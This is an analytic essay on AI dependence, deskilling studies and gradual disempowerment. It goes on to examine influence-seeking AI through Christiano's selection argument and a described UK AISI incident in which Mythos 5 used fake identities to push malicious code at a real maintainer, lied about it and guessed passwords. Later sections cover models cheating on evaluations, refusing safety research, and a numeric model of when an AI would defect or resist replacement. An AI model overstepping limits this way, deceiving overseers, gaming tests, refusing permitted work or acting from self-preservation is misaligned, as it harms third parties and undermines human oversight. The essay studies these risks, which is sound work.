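It is hard to know how much of the drop the AI caused. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed before and after, and that statistical adjustment probably didn't remove the whole difference. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

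A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate. The trial could have missed a small loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds, looks unlikely, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

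Both results could be right. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, and they cite evidence that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is helping. That habit might fade after a few weeks without the software. If so, a sudden outage would be more dangerous for a hospital than a planned withdrawal.

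The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence about doctors who rely heavily on AI, because the experienced group detected no more polyps with the software than without it and may have paid it little attention. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also reports no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss. AI could even help beginners. Among the six endoscopists in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with AI had better results later.

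In all of these studies, a doctor still performed the examination and decided what to remove, so we can learn little from them about skills that people stop practising altogether.

### What people did when AI went away

On 31 March 2023 the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in the country, as *Beyond Code* (2025) recounts. The ban gave economists an early natural experiment, because they could look for changes in Italian programmers' activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and publish code.

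The disruption was brief. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers affiliated with an organization were about half as likely to publish a new software release on the first two business days, but that releases then recovered. Their total activity showed no systematic change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, only a small decline in routine tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better work, and were about 10% more likely to have any output on the first two business days.

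But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few programmers could have forgotten how to work without it, and some may have got around the ban. The episode is useful mainly as a baseline, since it shows that losing the tool did little harm before people had reorganized their work around it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, yet the two-week group didn't spend significantly more or less time working. They saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for things they would otherwise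 have asked an AI system.

The study is fairly good evidence that an ordinary user can stop using AI for two weeks. It doesn't show that their work was as good without it, because the researchers measured hours, not output. Participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who would lose a job or fail a course without it would presumably have refused.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite kind of person, heavy users in South Korea who scored high on a questionnaire about dependency. The researchers asked them to avoid language models for four working days. The ten people in the final analysis, six of them students, kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards.

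The study's participants could still work without AI, but more slowly and often to a lower standard. One sent her professor emails in English without having ChatGPT correct them. An English teacher was surprised by how long it took to find materials, and had to adjust her schedule or work overtime. Others postponed tasks until the study ended, or dropped them. Asking another person for help felt like an imposition, though some who tried it found people more helpful than the software.

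Some of the answers suggest more than inconvenience. A junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. So even this study of heavy users did not observe her when going without ChatGPT would have been hardest.

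Taking AI away for a short time can make people look more or less dependent on it than they are. Four days is too short to relearn a skill or find another way of working, so the difficulties may look worse than they would after six months. But people who know the AI will soon be back can also postpone their hardest work, which makes the difficulties look smaller. Outages have the same limitation. When a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025, news reports described how much workers had come to rely on it, but how people handle an outage they expect to end soon doesn't show what they would do if it lasted.

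### Delegation at work

Data on individual users doesn't show how companies and governments are changing. For *Humans in the Loop*, MIT researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. The companies were in healthcare, retail, manufacturing, and the finance, insurance and real estate sector. Press reports on gradual disempowerment in October 2026, such as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, used this study as their workplace evidence.

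Its main finding is that workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. A customer service representative, for example, might watch a chatbot talk to a customer instead of talking to the customer directly. Armstrong and Shah compare this with machinists who went from operating a mill by hand to overseeing a computer-controlled one.

Some companies also used AI to reduce the need to consult colleagues. Instead of asking several experts for their views, a worker preparing a document could ask AI to predict what they would say from their past writing. This saves the experts' time, but it depends on a stock of expert work that people have to keep adding to. In the knowledge-collapse model, that stock shrinks.

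Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect of AI on the skills that jobs required. Some tools let people do a task with less expertise, while others required supervisors to know at least as much as before. The most mature projects often needed advice from experts close to the work. Companies also used AI in very different ways, which suggests that managers still had considerable choice. There is no sign here that these companies had lost the ability to stop using AI, but they were large and in the early stages of adopting it.

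Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising a task often doesn't keep a person able to do it. They draw on an old observation that the more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared to take over when it fails. AI agents, which carry out many steps without instructions for each one, make this worse because they produce more than a person can review. They also ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests.

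*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, reviews research in which even experienced developers took shortcuts with coding agents. They treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Careless approvals could also affect later systems if developers use those approvals as training data. The stakes would be higher inside an AI company, where code that a tired developer approves might help train or monitor the next model. But the paper gathers results from many settings, some of them self-reports, and doesn't establish how quickly supervisors lose their skills or how many already have.

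The evidence on governments and armed forces mostly concerns use rather than dependence. Sharma and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of parliamentary language that suggests British MPs have used chatbots to help write speeches, but those MPs could presumably still give speeches without them. In war, people still take part in all or most decisions even when AI contributes, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which predicts that the balance will shift toward AI as the technology improves. Rules that require a human in the loop, such as those in the EU's AI Act, can keep people formally involved for longer, but they don't guarantee that the human could do the job if the system stopped.

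### Could an institution go back?

Of the cases here, the Norwegian trial comes closest to showing an institution return to human operation. Three clinics stopped using the AI, and their doctors performed about as well as before. But the software had only advised them, and the clinics still had doctors who had worked there before it was introduced, so they did not have to rebuild any lost expertise. Doctors at the Polish centres also kept in practice, because the trial had them work without the software on some days. Doctors at a hospital that leaves it on permanently would not get that practice.

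The withdrawal studies are limited in a different way, because neither combined heavy reliance with a general loss of access. Italy lost ChatGPT all at once, but before people had had much time to rely on it. The Korean participants relied on AI heavily, but only ten of them gave it up, and everyone around them carried on as usual. An institution that lost its AI systems now could face both conditions, and someone who turned to a colleague for help might find the colleague stuck too.

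Individual skill is also a poor guide to how well an institution can work without AI. A police force might employ excellent detectives and still be unable to take over from its software, because it has only a tenth of the detectives it needs or they can't open the case files. A hospital whose doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen by a fifth might manage well enough by booking longer appointments and having a second doctor watch the screen.

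A direct test of dependence would be to switch off the AI across a whole department and count the work that didn't get done. The department would need its usual workload, and the test would have to last long enough that staff couldn't just postpone the difficult cases. This would be most disruptive for institutions that depend heavily on AI, so the first results will probably come from those that depend on it least.

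## Why might AI systems seek influence, and do today's models do so?

No city would order an automated police service that seeks influence for itself, so the sudden stage depends on such systems arising while developers are trying to build something else. Christiano argues that this could happen because training, the usual way of building AI systems, may not distinguish a system that seeks influence from one that does what people want.

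### The selection argument

During training, a program has a *policy*, a way of choosing what to do in each situation, which developers keep adjusting towards whatever scores well. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano assumes that continued progress will eventually produce policies that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals. A simpler program, such as one that can only send the nearest patrol car to an emergency, could hardly seek influence, because it has no use for something like a bigger budget.

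He then argues that influence is useful for many different goals. Extra money, authority and access to records could help a policy that aims at low complaint counts, high arrest counts or something its developers never thought of. Far fewer possible policies aim at the goal the developers intended. So among policies sophisticated enough to pursue goals, those that seek influence might be more common than those that pursue the intended goal.

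An influence-seeking policy would also do well in training. Developers deploy policies that score well, so scoring well is a good way to gain influence. A policy that understood this would behave during training just like one that simply did its job.

By itself, this only makes the two policies equal, so training would favor neither. The argument then depends on the claim that influence-seeking policies are more common. That claim is weak support, because training doesn't pick policies at random. The policies it reaches depend on where the program starts and which small changes raise its score.

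But the two policies earn different scores when the measure is a flawed proxy. A police system that really aims to improve safety will pass up chances to raise its score by discouraging complaints, while an influence-seeking system will take them. The flawed measures used in the slow stage could therefore favor influence-seeking systems, although they would equally favor a system that aims only to lower the complaint count.

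Finally, Christiano argues that giving more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved can backfire, because seeming well-behaved then becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. A careless test could even make matters worse, because an influence-seeking system would work hard to pass it and other systems might not. He calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and thinks they work only while whoever runs them has some advantage in understanding over the influence-seeking systems. Once AI systems can outthink people, these efforts will have to be automated too, and the same pressures will apply to them.

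This step is strongest if testers can observe a system only when it knows it is being watched. A bank that promotes employees who seem honest will promote some skilled embezzlers, but it can also check the accounts. For now, AI developers also have unusual ways to check. They can rerun a model in the same situation hundreds of times, change one fact, and read the reasoning it writes before it acts.

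Christiano gives one reason for reassurance. Training changes policies gradually, so a system might come to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. For example, the police system might already be trying to keep people safe by the time it could plan to take over the courts' records. But he argues that if the system's idea of its goal is still imperfect at that point, making it slightly more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as slightly improving that idea.

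So the order in which a system acquires its abilities matters. Christiano was writing in 2019, before developers started building general-purpose assistants by first training them on enormous amounts of human writing. These models learn in detail what people want very early in training, which seems to favour the reassuring story. But a system can learn what people want without pursuing it, and an influence-seeking system would need that knowledge too.

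Christiano thought it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it. He also didn't think the concern depended on the details of machine learning. Engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it performs better are running a search similar to machine learning, though they may understand the result better and so have more control over it.

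### Patterns that spread and patterns that plan

A more recent framework, the behavioral selection model, predicts an AI system's motivations by treating its behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the system that affect what it does. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour and weakens the others. A pattern has "influence through deployment" if it still affects behaviour in the version of the model that people use.

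A habit of checking arithmetic could have a great deal of influence through deployment without seeking anything, because it gets rewarded and persists. Influence in this sense is distinct from power over the world. Christiano's examples of influence-expanding patterns include corrupt bureaucrats, who plan, and organisms, which can spread without planning to. Training gives influence to whatever it rewards, almost by definition, but it takes a further argument to show that training produces systems that *seek* influence.

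In the behavioral selection model, several kinds of motivation could earn high reward. A system might aim at reward, or at being the version that developers select. It might pursue reward as a means to some long-term aim, as Christiano's influence-seeking policy does. Or it might have a mix of drives, such as an urge to finish tasks and an aversion to failing tests, that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour.

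The model supports Christiano's claim that an influence-seeking policy could survive training, but it makes it harder to infer that a system that survived training probably seeks influence. If all these motivations earn similar rewards, which one training produces depends on other things, such as which patterns were already present and which are simplest to learn.

The differences would appear in how the systems behave after training. A police system that seeks a high score might suppress complaints, then stop if the city no longer counted them. One with a strong urge to finish tasks might break the law to close a case but have no plans beyond that. A system with a long-term aim might behave perfectly for years before openly pursuing that aim.

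### Would most goals call for power?

Philosophers have examined the claim that many goals make influence useful. Nick Bostrom defined a *convergent instrumental goal* as one that, if achieved, would help an agent with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying switched on is the usual example, because a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has turned it off. Power looks like another, but Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that it is. Among critics, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them, while Thorstad argues that the existing theorems about power-seeking don't show what people have taken them to show.

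Those theorems make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals and surroundings. Tarsney uses a more general setting, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Because nobody knows the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no set of preferences ruled out.

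A simple case shows why power tends to be attractive in this setting. Suppose that one option leads to a single fixed outcome and another lets the agent choose later among $n$ different outcomes. Each of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so, ignoring ties, the probability that it prefers to keep its choices open is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is two in three if there are two outcomes to choose from, and 99% if there are 99.

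Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank every set of options that an agent might face. For example, a system might have to choose between a slightly larger budget that it is certain to get and a risky attempt to run the whole city. A system with modest aims would take the budget, while one whose aims required running the city might take the risk. Someone who knew nothing about the system's goals couldn't predict its choice.

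If one option would let an agent bring about any outcome, no other option could serve it better, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behavior better when an agent has a good chance of attaining absolute or near-absolute power. No model in a present-day test has that chance, so a lack of power-seeking in these tests would be only modest evidence about how a similar system would behave if it ran a country's police, payments and electricity.

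This partly supports the claim that many goals make influence useful, but it doesn't show whether training would produce or preserve such goals. Drawing goals at random is a way to represent ignorance about which goals an AI system will have, while developers are trying hard not to pick goals at random. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it is still unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies from AI systems will be hard.

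### An attack on a real software project

The theory allows for several motives, which can be hard to tell apart in the behavior of today's models. For example, a model that breaks rules to finish a task can look a lot like one that seeks influence. One way to distinguish them is to look at what the model does with whatever it gains. A model that is only overreaching should use extra access for the task and make no effort to keep it afterwards. A model that protects its goals should behave differently when it thinks training might change them. A model with a lasting aim to gain influence should show that aim across unrelated tasks, sometimes at the expense of the task itself.

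The most closely studied case took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had given seven models cybersecurity challenges that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

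In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then submitted a malicious change to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that after someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 described the problem as an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and investigators found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

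The conditions were unusual because UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, which had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Some runs had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits, and Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of its ten such runs. But faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the institute found that in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

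The institute believes the agent did all this to complete its task, and the record mostly fits. The agent used the fake identities to get the code accepted, and the code was meant to lead to the protected data. This was also a poor way to gain lasting influence. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and disabled internal access to the most capable models. A patient influence-seeking system would presumably have accepted failing the challenge to protect its reputation.

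One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so something the first agent had gained did outlast its own run. That makes this detail harder to dismiss, but task completion can still explain it, since the later agents had the same challenge to solve. The same conduct would be better evidence of a lasting aim if the agents' tasks were less closely related.

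### What happened when researchers replayed it

Mythos 5 might be excused if it thought everyone involved was part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tested this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading descriptions of real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment, where it could do no harm, or asked it about the maintainer.

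With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25.

So the model could reach the right judgment when asked, but it didn't apply that judgment while working. Five of the other six models in this comparison, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, also continued attacks that they said would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and action.

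Many of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were bad. It often cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is common among real programmers. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 such invalid justifications, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than Anthropic's less capable models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

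The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. They suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they couldn't check this without access to Anthropic's training process. If they are right, the incident resembles the patchwork of drives in the behavioral selection model, because a habit of finding excuses to continue could earn reward repeatedly without any plan behind it.

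Anthropic's own replays also suggest that Mythos 5 was especially prone to starting the attack. From one point in the original run, it did so 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum, comparing the two investigations, notes that recognizing the harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This looks more like continuing a task already underway than following a strategy. Anthropic said that the underlying failures "are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

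### How common is overreach?

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge, an in-scope target and a history of failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and what reasons it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
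|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack an easier target. The measured attack rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it ran out of room to reason in about three-quarters of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had thought they were real.

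Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, but UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Christiano's argument about rewarding systems that seem well-behaved applies here, because better values and better recognition of tests would both lower the score. But a model that recognizes a test could behave well because it has learned what a correct answer looks like, without having an ulterior aim.

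Besides the malicious code, Anthropic examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of UK AISI's test. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and that it also tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Investigators haven't confirmed that any of this compromised an actual system.

Breaking into an account is a small way of acquiring power, and attempts to do so fit the claim that access is useful for almost any goal, including completing an assignment. But these attempts don't show that models seek access for its own sake. To show that, researchers would have to see a model collect credentials that its task didn't require, or keep them for later.

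Milder rule-breaking is widespread. In a separate UK AISI study, all five models tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations unprompted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For example, they searched for answers online or attacked systems outside the exercise. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the specifics of training made a large difference.

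Järviniemi and colleagues' findings on capability are less reassuring. They saw attacks on outsiders become more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because stronger models can overcome more of the practical obstacles. Both findings could be true, since a more capable model might be no more inclined to break rules but more often able to do so. In that case, the decline among the newest Anthropic models would have to come from training, evaluation awareness or both.

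Overreach matters in the two-stage scenario even if no model has an aim beyond its task. When a cybersecurity challenge ends, a model no longer has a task-related reason to keep fake identities or stolen credentials. But a system assigned to keep a city's complaints low has a task with no end. If it were as persistent as Mythos 5, it would always have a reason to gain influence and to resist anyone who tried to take that influence away. The difference between overreach and a lasting aim therefore depends partly on the length of the task, which people choose when they delegate.

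### Reasoning about training

The selection argument requires more than persistence. An influence-seeking system must also understand that its behavior in training affects what happens later, and act accordingly. The hacking incidents provide little evidence about this because they happened during evaluations, not training.

If a language model reasoned during training about how its actions would shape future models, and acted to protect goals it believed its developers wanted, it would be protecting goals rather than seeking influence. The goals might well be harmless.

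Developers, however, use training to correct a model's mistakes, including mistakes about what they want. If a model shields its goals from training to serve its developers, it is protecting its own idea of what they want, and they become less able to correct that idea if it is wrong. In Christiano's reassuring scenario, gradual training keeps improving a roughly correct goal. This is less likely to work if the model starts protecting that goal while it is still only roughly correct.

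A model could even be dishonest to protect its honesty. If it believes one answer is right but sees that its graders expect another, it might reason that training would punish the honest answer and so weaken its honesty. It might then give the expected answer to prevent that.

It would be hard to tell whether this thought affected the answer, because a model aiming only for a good score would give the same one. The plan might also be self-defeating, because training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. A model that says something it doesn't believe in order to preserve its honesty may therefore become less honest.

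In a replay like UK AISI's, researchers could put such a model back in the same situation, tell it that nobody would use its answer for training, and see whether the answer changed. If it did, the model would have been acting at least partly to control its own future. Even then, wanting to stay honest is very different from wanting control over anything else. Both imagined cases illustrate how a capable model could treat its conduct in training as a means to an end, as Christiano's argument requires, but they give no reason to think that end would usually be influence.

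### Looking for a lasting aim

A model with a lasting aim to help AI systems gain influence might be expected to interfere with research on controlling them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four frontier models the role of coding assistant inside an AI lab and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. The study found no confirmed instances, though Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. Open refusals are inconvenient, but the lab knows about them and can give the work to someone else.

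Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about severe unauthorized actions that earlier versions of Mythos Preview took before the model's release in April 2026. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its findings, the company was "fairly confident" that these versions were trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing hidden goals.

The largest search for misconduct so far followed several incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of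 similar or greater severity. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts suggest that serious attacks on outsiders are very rare, though most of those transcripts would have offered no opportunity for one. The scan has two weaknesses as a search for influence-seeking. It used one Claude model to judge the conduct of others, which is the kind of automated immune system that Christiano worried about. It also looked for models that had reached the internet, whereas he expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and look harmless in their early years.

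## When would an influence-seeking system stop cooperating?

An influence-seeking police system may cooperate with the city that uses it for years, because good performance earns it a bigger budget and wider access. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that once people could no longer recover from a joint failure of many automated systems, influence-seeking systems would be "more interested in controlling influence after the resulting catastrophe" than in continuing to behave well. Their aims would not have changed, but cooperating would no longer be the best way to achieve them.

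This reversal of incentives connects the slow stage to the sudden stage, but Christiano describes it in only two sentences. A small model helps show the assumptions behind it.

### A threshold for defection

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. An influence-seeking system can continue to cooperate, which is worth $C$ to it, or it can defect, meaning that it takes what it can and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Successful defection is worth $W$ and failed defection is worth $L$. Let $p$ be the chance that people cannot recover control. On average, defection pays when $pW + (1-p)L$ is greater than $C$, which is the same as

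$$p > \frac{C-L}{W-L}$$

Suppose $W = 100$, $C = 30$ and $L = 0$, because the city shuts down any system that tries and fails. The threshold is 0.30. While the city still has its detectives and its police academy, $p$ might be 0.05, so defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 30. Years later the detectives have retired and $p$ has risen to 0.20, which is still below the threshold. Then a cyberattack disables much of the country's communications. For a few weeks $p$ is 0.40, defecting is worth 40, and the system stops cooperating. If the same attack had come while the detectives were still at work, it might have raised $p$ only to 0.15, and the system would have helped with the emergency.

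Dependence raises $p$ slowly and a crisis raises it suddenly, so $p$ will probably first cross the threshold during a crisis, as Christiano guessed.

Better terms for cooperating raise the threshold. If $C$ is 60 instead of 30, the threshold is 0.60, and the system keeps cooperating during the cyberattack. Better terms might mean more computing power to use freely, a guarantee against deletion, or some progress towards its ultimate goals.

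Dependence also changes the other numbers. A city that can't do without its police system may have to keep it running even after putting down its revolt. If that makes failure worth 10 to the system, the threshold falls from 0.30 to about 0.22. But a system that nobody can replace is also secure in its position, so $C$ may rise too. It could keep asking for more and getting it without defecting. Christiano's reversal therefore happens only if dependence raises the chance of success faster than it raises the threshold.

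The system acts on its own estimate of $p$, which can be wrong. It will act too soon if it overrates its chances, and hold back if it suspects a trap. For example, if it thinks half of all apparent opportunities are tests, then when a real opportunity has a 0.40 chance of success, the system will estimate its chance at 0.20.

### Which systems would make this calculation?

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, lists three groups of prerequisites for a system to seek power in the way people fear. The list appears in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

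Some conditions concern agency. The system has to make plans and choose between them, its plans have to drive what it does, and it has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. A language model, for example, can write a decent business plan without choosing its words as part of any plan of its own. The system also has to consider going rogue.

Other conditions concern motivation. The system has to care about what happens in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Someone with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but wouldn't have time to do it.

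The last group concerns incentives, which Carlsmith thinks people often neglect. It isn't enough that power would be useful to a system, because going rogue also has to look better than the best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants $10 million if she has to spend it on the run, and how much she fears getting caught. These correspond closely to $C$, $W$ and $L$. It also depends on how much she minds lying and stealing, which Carlsmith calls inhibition and which the simple model leaves out. If defecting would require acts that cost the system $I$ in its own estimation, whether or not it succeeds, the threshold becomes

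$$p > \frac{C+I-L}{W-L}$$

With $I = 20$ and the original numbers, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Inhibitions may protect people less from a very capable system, since it has more ways to take over and might find one its inhibitions don't rule out.

Carlsmith thinks earlier writing on AI risk could skip most of this analysis because it imagined a single system strong enough to take over the world easily. For such a system, $p$ is close to 1, so how bad failure would be hardly matters, and the system only has to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative. In the slow stage, $p$ can rise without any one system becoming that strong, because people become less able to recover. Carlsmith calls the broader situation a "global vulnerability condition", in which people stay in power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, or because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed.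 Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligent agents probably leads there, but finds it much less clear whether the agents would then have sufficient reason to go rogue.

The threshold model doesn't describe every automated system. A dispatch system whose only goal is fast response times tonight gains nothing from running the city next year. But people will want some systems to plan further ahead, for example to help a company grow over five years. Carlsmith adds that a system could acquire long-term goals that nobody intended, such as a notion of harmlessness that includes harm in the distant future.

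Narrow goals are only partly reassuring. A system that wants one modest thing and already has it might value cooperation at 95 and world domination at 100, so it would defect only if $p$, its chance of a successful takeover, were above 0.95. But if takeover became that easy, even a small gain in certainty could lead it to defect. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded.

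For risk-averse systems, the formula works if $W$, $C$ and $L$ measure how much the system values each outcome, but it goes wrong if they measure money or computing power. Someone who would be almost as happy with a comfortable salary as with the whole world might put $C$ at 90, even though the salary is a tiny fraction of the world's resources.

A system that doesn't meet these conditions can still do a lot of damage in a crisis, but not because its incentives reversed.

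### Why a system might act too early

So far $C$ has been a fixed sum, but part of the value of cooperating is the chance to defect later, when the odds are better. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of success if it defects today and expects an 80% chance next year. If it is 90% sure that it will still be running then, waiting is worth at least $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 72$, compared with 40 for defecting now, so it waits. If it learns that its operator will probably replace it, and lowers its estimate of surviving the year to 40%, the chance to defect next year is worth only $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 32$. Unless the year's cooperation is worth at least another 8 to it, it defects now, even though it will probably fail.

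When replacement is certain and imminent, $C$ falls almost to $L$ and the threshold falls almost to zero. A system with a 5% chance of success might then try, and people would stop it 19 times out of 20. Expecting retraining to replace its goals has a similar effect on a system, because it would no longer pursue its present goals afterward.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law puts AI systems in this position. An AI system is its developer's property, and if its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Threatening worse punishments wouldn't help much, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has little left to lose.

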